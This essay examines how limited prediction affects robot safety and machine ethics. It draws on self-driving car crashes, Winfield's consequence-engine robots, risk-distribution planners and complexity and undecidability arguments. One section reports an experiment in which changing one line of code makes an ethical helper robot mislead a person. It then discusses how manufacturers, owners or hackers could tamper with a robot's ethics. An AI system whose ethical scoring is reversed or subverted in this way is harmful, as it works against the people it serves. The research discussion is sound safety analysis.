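Simulations of Volvo's own emergency braking support this. Uber had removed a row of seats to make room for computers and other equipment, and had switched off the braking system that came with the car, partly because Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The standard car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, also tested a real car with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

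More computation might also have helped by running a larger network that recognised a woman with a bicycle sooner. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The NTSB doesn't say whether this version needed a faster computer. But it also kept an object's tracking history when the object's class changed, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere and no longer suppressed braking, which all take little computation.

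Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before, and the car reported no faults, so poor sensing is not a good explanation either. The software failed to interpret the readings and kept changing its classification of her, and its design made it lose information with each change. The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

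### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes how she got out of a car in a queue and quickly crossed the road in front of it, behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries. The investigation is still open.

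Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before it hit her. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. If those figures are right, the car's quick reaction greatly reduced the force of the collision. If both drivers brake equally hard, at about 0.8 g, the human would have started braking about a quarter of a second later than the car.

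Koopman, an emeritus professor who works on the safety of driverless cars, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this is the wrong comparison. The modelled human starts reacting when the child becomes visible, but a careful driver would already have slowed down outside a school at drop-off time. Koopman also told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but worse safety records (*Robot vs. human*, 2026). NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough, given the other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

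We can estimate how much a slower approach would have mattered. Braking over a fixed distance takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed. Waymo's car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, so for another approach speed $v_0$ and the same braking distance, the speed at impact would be

$$v=\sqrt{v_0^2-(17^2-6^2)}$$

This reaches zero when $v_0$ is just under 16 miles per hour. At 15, the car would have stopped before it reached her. A 15-mile-per-hour school zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact.

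By the same formula, with 14 in place of 6, a modelled human who had slowed to about 11 miles per hour before the child appeared would have hit her at 6, no harder than the Waymo car did, despite slower reactions. These estimates slightly understate the benefit of slower driving, because a slower car also travels less far before it starts to brake. They also assume that the child would have been in the same place, although she might have been further across the road if the car had arrived a moment later.

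Koopman's criticism is a convincing objection to Waymo's comparison, but it doesn't show that the car drove worse than most people would have. The car was already going 8 mph below the 25 mph limit. At 25 mph, the impact speed would have been at least 19 mph, even with the car's quick reactions. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal agency, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would help outsiders judge how much warning the scene gave.

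To slow down outside a school, a robot needs only a rough estimate of the chance that some child will come out from between the parked cars, not a prediction of a particular child's movements. Making that estimate takes little computation while the robot is acting, and engineers could even write it as a rule about schools and times of day. A household robot carrying hot oil could similarly slow down whenever it passes a place where a child might be hidden.

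### Telling the causes apart

In Santa Monica, unlike in Tempe, a slightly faster response might have prevented the collision. If the car braked at about 0.8 g, it needed roughly half a metre more to stop, a distance it covered in 0.06 seconds at 17 miles per hour. A sensor that could see over the SUV could also have helped, as could approaching a little over 1 mile per hour slower. When several small changes would each have been enough, it makes little sense to single out one limiting factor. Slowing down is still the easiest change because it needs no new equipment, and it also leaves a margin for other delays.

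To find out which changes would have prevented a failure, engineers can replay the recorded sensor readings and change one thing at a time. They can give the software unlimited time, supply the true position of everyone nearby, retrain it on more examples or alter a rule. This works well until the changed robot would have acted differently. After that, the recording no longer applies, so engineers have to simulate how people would have responded.

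When a robot fails, it is hard to tell whether it lacked experience or was badly designed, especially if it uses a trained network. Investigators of the Uber crash could identify the rule that discarded the tracking history because someone had written it. If a trained policy ignored where a child had just been, engineers would have no such rule to find. The cause might be too few training examples of children moving out of sight, or a network with no memory. To find out, engineers would have to retrain the network once with more examples and once with memory added.

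Even a company with excellent records can find it hard to fix a known failure. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars after its cars drove past stopped school buses in Austin. The NTSB is investigating further incidents there on 12 and 14 January 2026. The software update either did not reach the cars involved or did not fully correct the cause.

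## Robots that make moral choices by predicting harm

In Tempe and Santa Monica, slowing down sooner would have protected the person in danger without seriously endangering anyone else, so neither car faced a hard moral choice. The right choice is less clear when every action, including stopping, puts someone at risk. One proposal is for the robot to simulate its possible actions, predict how badly each would hurt people, and take the least harmful one. Its moral choice then depends directly on its predictions. This is a simple form of consequentialism, the theory that an action is right or wrong because of its results.

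### The consequence engine

The roboticist Alan Winfield and two colleagues built a small robot that works this way. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call its central component a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can operate without it, and it can override the controller's choice of action. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, describes these parts:

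- The world model represents the surroundings and their physics, including any hazards.
- The robot model represents the robot's own body and the other moving agents nearby.
- An exact copy of the robot's controller makes the simulated robot react as the real one would, for example by swerving around an obstacle.
- The evaluator scores each simulated result from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous), separately for the robot and for each person.

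In each cycle, a tracking system supplies everyone's current position and direction. The engine simulates the actions one at a time, scores each result, and makes a recommendation only after scoring them all.

The number of actions the robot can evaluate depends on how much its simulator can compute in each cycle. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time and had half a second per cycle, so it could simulate 300 seconds of events. Winfield and colleagues simulated each action 10 seconds ahead, which allowed about 30 actions. Simulating 20 seconds ahead would have allowed only 15. The simulator needed more computing power than the robot could carry, so it ran on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi.

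Suppose a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground, and only the robot can detect it. Winfield and colleagues score four actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person and blocks her path |
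| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

Here the person's safety depends on what the robot does, so the rule requires it to pick the action with the lowest score for her. The robot therefore goes right, even though this means a collision. If she were equally safe whatever it did, it would protect itself instead.

### If the person might stop unaided

The table assumes that the person will certainly walk into the hole. Suppose instead that there is a chance $p$ that she will notice it and stop. Standing still then has an expected danger score for her of

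$$10(1-p)$$

while blocking her path still scores 4. Standing still is better when $10(1-p)<4$, which means when $p$ is above 0.6. At $p=0.5$ the scores are 5 for standing still and 4 for blocking, and at $p=0.7$ they are 3 and 4.

An error in the robot's estimate of $p$ therefore matters only if it moves the estimate across 0.6, and that threshold depends on the danger scores. If blocking has a danger score of $c$, standing still is better when $p$ is above $1-c/10$. If the robot is holding a pan of hot oil, bumping into a child might score 8, and the robot should then stand still if the chance that she will stop is above 0.2.

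The calculation also assumes that the robot would bump into the person even if she was about to stop. If she would stop early enough to avoid the robot as well, blocking has an expected score of only $4(1-p)$, so blocking is better than standing still for every $p$ below 1. The robot therefore has to predict both whether and when she would stop.

The 2014 robot effectively set $p$ to zero by assuming that everyone would continue in a straight line at the same speed. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes a later version that could call out "danger!" If the other party answered "ok, understood", the robot reclassified that party as responsible and didn't intervene. Asking is an easy way to improve a forecast, but a small child might give the right answer and still keep walking toward the danger.

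### One person in danger, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine with palm-sized wheeled robots. A second robot played the person, and the hole was a marked-off square recorded only in the first robot's software. When the first robot was alone, it steered around the hole every time. When the second robot headed for the hole, the first left its route, cut in front and made the second robot swerve away in every run.

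The researchers then added another robot in the role of a second person, at the same distance from the hole. They deliberately gave the rescuer no rule for choosing between the two, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), which Winfield wrote, gives the results of 33 runs:

| Result | Runs | Share |
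|---|---|---|
| Saved both | 3 | 9% |
| Saved one | 16 | 48% |
| Saved neither | 14 | 42% |

These counts agree with the original paper, which reports that the robot saved at least one of the others in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. In the runs where it saved neither, it had time to save one. Videos showed the robot starting toward one, turning toward the second, and losing too much time.

### Weak prediction or no commitment

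The robot's forecasts were crude but good enough for it to save another robot every time only one was in danger. Errors shrank as it got closer, because the engine restarted from updated positions every half second.

Better forecasts of the other two robots would not have stopped the rescuer from switching between them. If it could reach either robot but not both, even a perfect simulation would predict one rescue and one fall for either choice. The two options would score equally, and slight measurement noise could reverse the choice at the next cycle. Winfield told Create Digital that the robot recalculated everything from scratch, so it could change its decision every half second.

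Suppose both people will reach the hole in 10 seconds and the robot needs 6 seconds to reach either one. If it spends $t$ seconds going toward the first and then turns back, it will reach the second after $2t+6$ seconds, so it must turn back within 2 seconds to save the second. After a longer detour it can save only the first, and if it turns again it may save nobody. The engine didn't allow for this because it simulated each rescue as if the robot would carry it through, and in that sense it failed to predict the robot's own future choices.

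The robot was therefore indecisive mainly because nothing committed it to a choice. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, attribute the indecision to the robot's lack of a lasting memory, but they call sticking to the first decision "just as bad". They are right about a robot that can never change its target, since the robot should go to the second person if the first stops unaided. Under a better rule, the robot would keep its current target unless switching would reduce the predicted harm by more than some margin.

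Such a rule doesn't settle whom to save first. A reader of Winfield's blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) pointed out that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots break exact ties at random and then stick to the result. In the symmetrical trials, choosing by any method and sticking to the choice would probably have saved more robots than reconsidering every half second, though some people object to leaving a rescue to chance.

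In another experiment that Winfield describes, a robot with a consequence engine had to get down a corridor where five others were moving. When it used prediction, the likelihood of another robot coming too close fell to zero, but according to Scientific American the trip took 50% longer than going straight through. Winfield also describes an experiment in which two robots with consequence engines approached each other. In one of five runs, each predicted that the other would go straight on, both turned the same way, and they had to dodge again before they could pass. A robot whose forecasts treat people as moving objects can fail in the same way when the people are also trying to predict its movements.

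### Humanoid robots and orders

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, repeated the work with two NAO humanoids, which are about 60 centimetres tall. One played the person, and the other ran an "ethical layer" that simulated up to five possible destinations about once a second. It predicted where the person was going from the direction of her gaze. To score her safety, it used the distance $d$, in metres, between her predicted final position and a dangerous spot:

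$$\text{safety}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}$$

The score was about 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and nearly 1 at a metre. If an action would leave her with a score of 0.75 or less, or within about 36 centimetres of the danger, the layer rated that action only on her safety. Otherwise it rated the action on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot was obeying her orders.

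With these scores, the robot avoided danger when nobody needed it, went into danger when the person ordered it to, and left its route to block her when she was heading for danger. If she had already ordered it to go elsewhere, it blocked her first and then carried out the order. The robot could walk more than twice as fast as she could, which made the rescues much easier.

The layer overrode the robot's current behaviour only if the best action scored at least 0.2 more than the next best. The researchers added this margin to prevent needless switching. But Winfield reports that in trials with two people in danger, the humanoid still changed course in three runs out of five, and he calls it "pathologically indecisive". If those trials used the same margin, as his description suggests, it was too small or measured the wrong thing. It depended only on the difference between the two best scores,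 not on what the robot had already begun to do.

### How one line turned the helper into an adversary

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) describes a guessing game between two humanoid robots, one playing a person and the other her robot assistant. The person must step on one of two buttons, and only the assistant knows which is correct. The assistant can do nothing, or it can walk to or point to either button. It predicts where she would end up after each action and calculates a desirability score from her distance to the wrong button.

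As a helper, the robot takes the action with the highest score for her. If she is heading for the wrong button, doing nothing scores about 0.08 and pointing to the right one scores nearly 1, so it points. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that determines whose score counts:

| Desirability of an action | Robot's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The person's score | Points to the right button if she is heading for the wrong one |
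| The robot's own score | Goes to the right button itself and may block her |
| The person's score with a minus sign | Points to the wrong button if she is heading for the right one |

The minus sign turns 0.08 and 1 into −0.08 and −1, so doing nothing now scores higher when she is about to make a mistake. The robot's predictions are as accurate as before, but it now lets her make the mistake.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the risk of someone tampering with a robot's ethics raises serious doubts about building explicit ethical choice into driverless cars and other safety-critical machines. A manufacturer might alter the code to exploit customers, an owner might choose bad settings, or a hacker might take over a whole fleet. Encryption and checks against a secure server would help, but Vanderelst and Winfield doubt these would stop a determined attacker. In Robohub's *Why ethical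 robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield says he had thought two years earlier that the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but was no longer sure. He still leans against building them, as the title of his 2025 talk shows, and he says in the talk that none are in real-world use.

The experiment shows convincingly that accurate prediction doesn't ensure that a robot behaves well, but it is weaker evidence against giving robots explicit ethical rules in particular. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that robots without such rules are harder to turn into weapons, because an ethical robot's behaviour depends on a few rules that an attacker can target. But an ordinary driving program that predicts pedestrians' paths and penalises collisions has the same weakness, since someone could reverse the penalty. To remove the danger, engineers would have to either do without the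 predictions, which would make the car less safe, or protect the code that uses them.

### Distributing risk among road users

A car usually has to choose between small risks rather than certain injuries. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner for such choices. It generates many possible paths and calculates the risk each one poses to every road user. It follows the path that minimizes its cost function for one time step, then plans again.

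The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by its predicted harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network forecasts where others will go and how uncertain each forecast is, which gives the collision probability. The harm estimate comes from a formula fitted to US crash records and depends mainly on how much the collision would change the person's speed. For example, if a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The estimate also depends on whether the person is inside a vehicle or is a pedestrian or cyclist, but not on age or gender.

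Geisslinger and colleagues combine four principles for distributing these risks:

- The Bayes principle minimises the average risk to everyone.
- The equality principle minimises the differences between people's risks.
- The maximin principle minimises the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk of people who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules.

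They also set a maximum acceptable risk, which the car may exceed only if it has no other option. The maximum can't be zero, because a car allowed no risk would never move.

The first three principles can each favour a different path. Suppose a car with one passenger is near a cyclist and can pass close to her, pass with more room, or slow down behind her. The figures are invented, and the probabilities are much higher than in ordinary traffic:

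| Path | Passenger: probability × harm | Cyclist: probability × harm | Average risk | Difference in risk | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1% × 0.1 = 0.001 | 1% × 0.8 = 0.008 | **0.0045** | 0.007 | 0.8 |
| Pass with more room | 2% × 0.3 = 0.006 | 0.5% × 0.8 = 0.004 | 0.005 | **0.002** | 0.8 |
| Slow down | 5% × 0.2 = 0.010 | 1% × 0.4 = 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.006 | **0.4** |

The planner adds the principles together using weights:

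$$J=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

where $J_B$ is the average risk, $J_E$ the average difference, $J_M$ the worst harm raised to a power $\gamma$, and $J_R$ the reduction for responsibility. The power, which is at least 1, makes the worst harm count for less. If the first three weights are equal and nobody is responsible, the car in the example slows down when $\gamma$ is 22 or less and passes with more room when it is 23 or more. No fact about the road determines which value is right. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to public agreement.

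The principles also differ in how much prediction they need. If the true probability of hitting the cyclist is twice the estimate on every path, the path with the lowest average risk changes from one that passes close to the cyclist to one that leaves more room. The maximin choice stays the same, because it depends only on which collisions are possible and how severe they would be. Maximin therefore suits a robot with poor probability estimates, but it can make the robot accept a likely injury to avoid a very unlikely disaster.

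Geisslinger and colleagues say that the responsibility term will never make the planner try to increase a responsible person's risk, but the formulas in their 2022 text don't guarantee this. The formulas divide the total risk by the number of road users, but not the reduction for responsibility. With ten road users, the two terms together would fall as a person's risk rose if that person's responsibility value were above 0.1. The other terms might outweigh this effect, and the released code may differ from the text, but this is the same kind of fault as the minus sign in the humanoid's code.

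In 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, they compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner left the car with about the same risk as the selfish planner did and reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. There were few crashes to compare, but the harm in them broadly followed the same pattern, except that pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar amounts of harm under the ethical and selfish planners.

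These results show that a planner can shift risk away from vulnerable people with little added risk to its passengers, but not that it would do so in real traffic. The simulated road users never reacted to the car, so the simulations couldn't test the responsibility principle. The planner allowed for uncertainty about where others would go, but not for the possibility that its sensors had missed someone.

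### When moral theories disagree

Winfield's danger scores and the car's harm scale both measure every injury on a single scale. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, object that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which few people believe. A milder example, from *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), is that a trip to Hawaii is clearly worth more than an apple, but it is hard to say how much more. People also disagree about whether only outcomes matter, so a robot may be uncertain about which moral theory is right as well as about what will happen.

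Kolker and colleagues' planner evaluates a plan separately under each moral theory. Under one theory it might count deaths, while under another it records only whether the plan breaks the law. The people responsible for the robot can rank the theories or leave them equal. If they are equal, the planner uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. It considers each way a plan could turn out and checks whether someone looking back could fairly criticise the choice. Suppose a company can develop either a beauty product or a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. Even if the drug failed, no one could fairly criticise the company for choosing it, because the risk was reasonable. They could criticise it for choosing the beauty product, because it would have missed the chance to save lives.

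In Kolker and colleagues' planner, an outcome is open to criticism under a moral theory if another plan could have turned out better by that theory's standard and was also expected to do better. The planner adds up the probabilities of these outcomes for each theory and picks the plan with the lowest total.

The main example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and must survive two hours until the next delivery. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving is $0.4^2$, or 16%. He could steal insulin from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. If he steals it, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die.

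If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected score of −5 and waiting −8.4. A theory that counts deaths therefore favours stealing, while one that forbids all theft favours waiting. If people rank one theory above the other, the planner follows the higher-ranked one. If the theories rank equally, it compares how likely each action is to be wrong under the theory that opposes it. Waiting is wrong under the first theory whenever Hal dies, which has a probability of 0.84. Stealing is wrong under the second in every outcome, so its probability is 1. The planner therefore recommends that Hal wait, although he will probably die.

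Although the planner avoids specifying how bad theft is relative to death, it counts a certain theft as worse than an almost certain death when the theories are equal. Even if waiting gave Hal a 99% chance of dying, the total for waiting would be 0.99 and the planner would still reject stealing. Ranking the theories prevents this, but then someone has to make the moral judgement that the method was meant to avoid.

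Other methods handle the disagreement differently. Kolker and colleagues describe a system by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman that gives each theory a limited supply of votes, with more weight for theories that people find more credible. Another planner maximises ordinary performance subject to a moral constraint, but there may be no plan that satisfies it. Kolker's planner always returns a plan, choosing the least objectionable one that fits its budget.

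Planning was fast in their tests. On an ordinary laptop, the planner solved seven versions of a more detailed insulin problem, with 20 ten-minute steps, in 52 to 77 milliseconds. But the problem was small, the planner worked out everything before acting, and the researchers supplied every probability. Exact planning can become intractable as problems grow, and a robot that slips with a pan of hot oil would also have to estimate the probabilities itself before the oil spilled.

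## Arguments that limited prediction makes moral action unreliable

Having to estimate probabilities quickly is a practical difficulty that better engineering might reduce. But several writers argue that no robot could act morally in a reliable way, however well it was engineered. They give four main reasons: moral judgement takes too much computation, some moral questions have no general method of solution, nobody can list all the facts that might matter, and the largest consequences are too far in the future to predict. These limits are mostly real, but the arguments usually also depend on a weaker assumption about what acting morally requires.

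### The argument from cost

1. To act rightly, a robot has to work out which of its possible actions are morally permissible.
2. Under any plausible moral theory, this can take more computation than the robot can do in the time available.
3. Therefore, a robot cannot reliably act rightly.

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, made an early attempt to measure how much computation it takes to evaluate actions morally. Judging actions by hedonism was less complex than judging them by their consequences or by duties, and the last two were in equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that judging by consequences and judging by duties both took exponential time in Reynolds's worst case.

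Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, studied whole plans instead of single actions. A plan may have to make things worse briefly to make them much better later, so judging each action separately can give the wrong answer. In their model, the robot knows exactly what every action does. Each action and fact has a number, which is negative if the action or fact is morally bad. The value of an outcome is the sum of the numbers for the facts that hold at the end.

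They tried six principles on two familiar dilemmas. In one, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the bystander can stop the tram only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever? | Push the man? | Cost of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
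| Duty | None of its actions is bad in itself | Yes | No | Polynomial time |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable outcome is better | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Leaving out some of its actions would not prevent any harm | No | No | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan would prevent any of the harm | No | No | PSPACE-complete |
| No harm as a means | None of the harm helps to achieve the goal | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
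| Double effect | It uses no bad action or harmful means, aims at something good and nothing bad, and does more good than harm | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |

A problem is in co-NP if a "no" is quick to confirm once someone has found the right evidence. For "do no harm", the evidence is a set of actions that the robot could have left out to prevent the harm. Finding that set can take a long time, because checking the actions one by one isn't enough. Suppose a plan makes the robot spill water on the tiles twice. The floor stays dry only if the robot leaves out both spills. Each action can be kept or left out, so a plan with $n$ actions has $2^n$ versions. If simulating each version takes a millisecond, checking them all takes about a second for ten actions, 17 minutes for 20 and 12 days for 30.

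Judging a plan by utilitarianism can take even more computation, because the robot has to compare the plan with everything else it could have done. Lindner and colleagues prove this by building an ordinary planning problem into the moral question. Suppose the robot earns one point for an easy task and could earn another only by getting the pan onto the balcony. A plan that earns just the first point is permissible only if no plan gets the pan there. So to judge the plan, the robot has to find out whether the balcony problem has a solution.

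### Duties are not always cheaper

The check in the first row of the table is quick only because someone has already labelled pushing people off bridges as bad, so the robot doesn't have to work out why an action deserves that label. The quick check therefore doesn't confirm the common belief that duties are easier to compute than consequences. Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm, sounds like a simple duty, but checking it is as hard as checking utilitarianism.

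*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) shows how the amount of computation a duty requires depends on its wording. If the golden rule requires a robot to treat others according to its own preferences, the robot must check each action against each preference. With 30 actions and 20 preferences, that is 600 checks. If it must use the preferences of four other people instead, there are 2,400 checks, which is still very few. Learning what those people prefer is harder. A more demanding duty requires everyone to follow the rules that would be best for all if nobody had a reason to deviate from them. Finding such rules is NP-hard even in a simplified game where everybody's interests are known.

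Judging actions by their consequences can also take little or much computation. Suppose the robot has ten possible actions and a perfect adviser who tells it how good any result would be. To find the best single action, the robot must ask ten questions. If it can combine actions, it must ask 1,023, and if their order matters too, about 9.9 million. Without the adviser, it has to predict the results itself. Calculating exact probabilities is NP-hard for an arbitrary network of causes, and so is approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy, but both are easy for some simple networks, such as a chain in which each event depends only on the one before.

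So Stenseke is right to reject any general ranking of the two theories. Apparent disagreements about duties, such as the one between Reynolds and Lindner's group, may reflect differences in how much of the judgement people have done in advance.

### Virtues and stored rules

A virtue such as kindness is a disposition that a person acquires through practice, so Stenseke treats virtue ethics as a problem of learning. A trained robot might then act well with little computation at the time, but it would need enough examples first. Learning theory gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose a learner has to pick one of $N$ possible rules, and the correct one is among them. If its chosen rule fits $m$ random examples perfectly, its error rate is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-p$, provided that

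$$m\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln N+\ln\frac{1}{p}\right)$$

If a robot describes a kitchen with 60 yes-or-no facts, and the right rule requires each fact to be true, requires it to be false, or ignores it, there are $3^{60}$ possible rules. To be 95% confident of going wrong less than once in 109,000 situations, the robot would need about 7.5 million correctly labelled examples, which is a lot, but a company could collect them. If the right rule could instead assign any verdict to any situation, the robot could learn nothing from the examples about the situations they leave out. The guarantee also covers only situations like those in the examples, so it doesn't extend to unfamiliar homes.

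Stenseke and Balkenius tested how much computation a stored rule can save. They simulated ten situations, each with several possible actions whose values lay between −40 and +40. Three programs made 300 decisions each, and the researchers counted the steps each decision took:

- An exploring program tried every action, then compared all the recorded values each time it had to choose.
- A satisficing program took the first action it found with a good enough value.
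- A hybrid program also tried everything, but then stored the best action for each situation as a rule.

The satisficing program was much quicker than the exploring one but produced worse results. The hybrid reached the same best values as the exploring program with a twentieth of the computation. The hybrid's rule is a saved calculation about consequences, so the two kinds of theory work together.

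The experiment clearly demonstrates the saving but gives little indication of how large it would be in a real home, where situations never repeat exactly and consequences vary. The learning method is also dangerous, because the hybrid tries every action once, including those worth −40, and a household robot can't be allowed to spill oil on a child to learn how harmful that is. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend full exploration only where no action has a devastating result. A stored rule can also become outdated, because a robot that no longer compares alternatives won't notice when a better one appears.

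### Why the cost rarely decides a moral choice

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible", which follows if a perfect machine must always find the best action. But in moral choices, as in planning generally, a reliable machine only needs to find an acceptable action in nearly all the situations it meets.

The definitions in the table make checking a plan easier than the complexity classes suggest. A plan that leaves nobody harmed satisfies three of the principles: do no harm, Asimov's first law and no harm as a means. One simulation of the plan is enough to show that nobody is harmed. Only a plan that leaves somebody harmed needs the checks that take more computation, and how much they take depends on the plan's length. A robot that slips with the pan has time for perhaps one action, so there is almost nothing to leave out or rearrange, and its difficulty is predicting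 where the oil will go.

The argument from computing time is strongest for long plans in which some harm is unavoidable. If a robot had to evacuate several people from a burning building in 50 actions and could not save them all, checking every version of its plan at a millisecond each would take over 35,000 years. The robot would have to rely on an approximation and might miss a better plan.

These shortcuts also assume that the robot knows what will happen. But a trip with hot oil always involves some chance of a burn, so somebody has to choose the level of risk that counts as harm. Otherwise no trip would pass the quick check.

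Stenseke's moral tractability thesis holds that human moral thinking can solve only problems that need a realistic amount of computation. If this is true, it limits what a moral theory can reasonably expect of anyone. The thesis weakens the argument based on robots' computational limits, because a theory that requires impossible calculations from a robot requires them from people too. We could respond by rejecting the theory or by denying that it requires anyone to do the calculations.

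### The argument from undecidability

The best-known undecidable question, called the halting problem, is whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing published the basic result in 1936, and there is a short proof that no program can answer the question in every case.

Suppose a checker could always correctly predict whether a program will stop or run forever on a given input. We could then write a program, D, that takes any program's code and uses the checker to predict what that program will do when given its own code as input. If the checker predicts that the program will stop, D runs forever, and if it predicts that the program will run forever, D stops. When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts D will do, so a checker that is always correct can't exist.

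Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, builds the following argument on this result:

1. A moral agent must be certain to reach a decision in every situation, and in time.
2. No checker can determine, for every program and situation, whether the program will reach a decision.
3. Therefore, nobody can be certain that a robot will always reach one.
4. Therefore, the robot is not a moral agent.

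Passamonti's example is a military drone on its way to destroy aircraft at an enemy base. It has learned commitments to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. After it decides to strike, civilians gather near the target. The drone begins to reconsider, but if its calculation never ends, it carries out its last decision and strikes. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine beforehand whether the drone will reach a new decision, and argues that the halting problem makes such a machine impossible. He limits his conclusion to machines that learn their moral principles from data, and leaves open whether it holds for machines with programmed rules.

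Engineers can prove that a particular program stops, even though the halting problem rules out a checker that works for all programs. The proof is especially easy for a typical trained network. The robot policy in our earlier computing budget performs about $6\times10^{12}$ operations per pass, whatever its camera input or parameters. We can therefore know when it will finish, even if nobody understands how it reaches its output. Passamonti argues that because learned knowledge is obscure, we can't know whether the machine will decide, but that doesn't follow for networks like this one.

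Engineers can also set a time limit. There may be no general way to tell whether a program will ever answer, but engineers can find out whether it answers within two seconds by running it for two seconds. If it hasn't answered by then, the robot takes its fallback action. Passamonti's drone is dangerous because its default is to strike. If its default were to abort the mission, an endless calculation would spare the civilians. Passamonti might object that a drone that aborts because of a timer hasn't made a moral decision. That may be true, but it affects whether the drone counts as a moral agent, not how often it wrongly kills people.

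Passamonti also assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision. But people sometimes freeze, and nobody can prove in advance that they won't. If moral agency requires proof that the agent will always reach a decision, then humans aren't moral agents either.

### Correct decisions under a deadline

A time limit ensures that the robot acts but not that it chooses correctly, so it doesn't answer the stronger argument that Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) make in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They construct a situation in which nothing is random and one of two choices is clearly better, yet no algorithm can always determine which. They admit that the situation is artificial.

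Suppose an unfamiliar program controls a gas valve. If the program ever stops, the valve will open and the gas will kill someone in the next room. A robot can prevent this by cutting the power, but that will destroy a week of somebody's work. The robot should cut the power if the program would eventually stop, and leave it alone if the program would run forever. A robot that chose correctly for every possible program would have solved the halting problem.

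A sensible robot would cut the power without solving anything, because losing a week of work is much less serious than a death. It would sometimes destroy the work needlessly, but the choice would be reasonable given the information it had. The theorem shows that no robot can always choose the action that turns out best, but it doesn't follow that a robot must take unreasonable risks.

This suggests a general method in which the robot acts only if it can prove, before its deadline, that the action is safe according to its model, and otherwise refuses. If its proofs are sound, it never approves an action that is unsafe according to the model. But it must also refuse some safe actions, because a robot that approved every safe action and no unsafe one, for all possible programs, would be the impossible checker described above.

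Refusing to take any risk can stop a robot from doing useful work in a kitchen. At the speeds in our first example, the robot and a running child come 2.5 metres closer in the second the robot needs to respond and lift the pan out of reach. To be sure of avoiding a collision, the robot could take a step only if no child could be hidden within that distance. In many kitchens it would never get past the table. Walking more slowly hardly helps, because the child covers most of the 2.5 metres. The robot would have to accept a small risk or leave the pan where it is.

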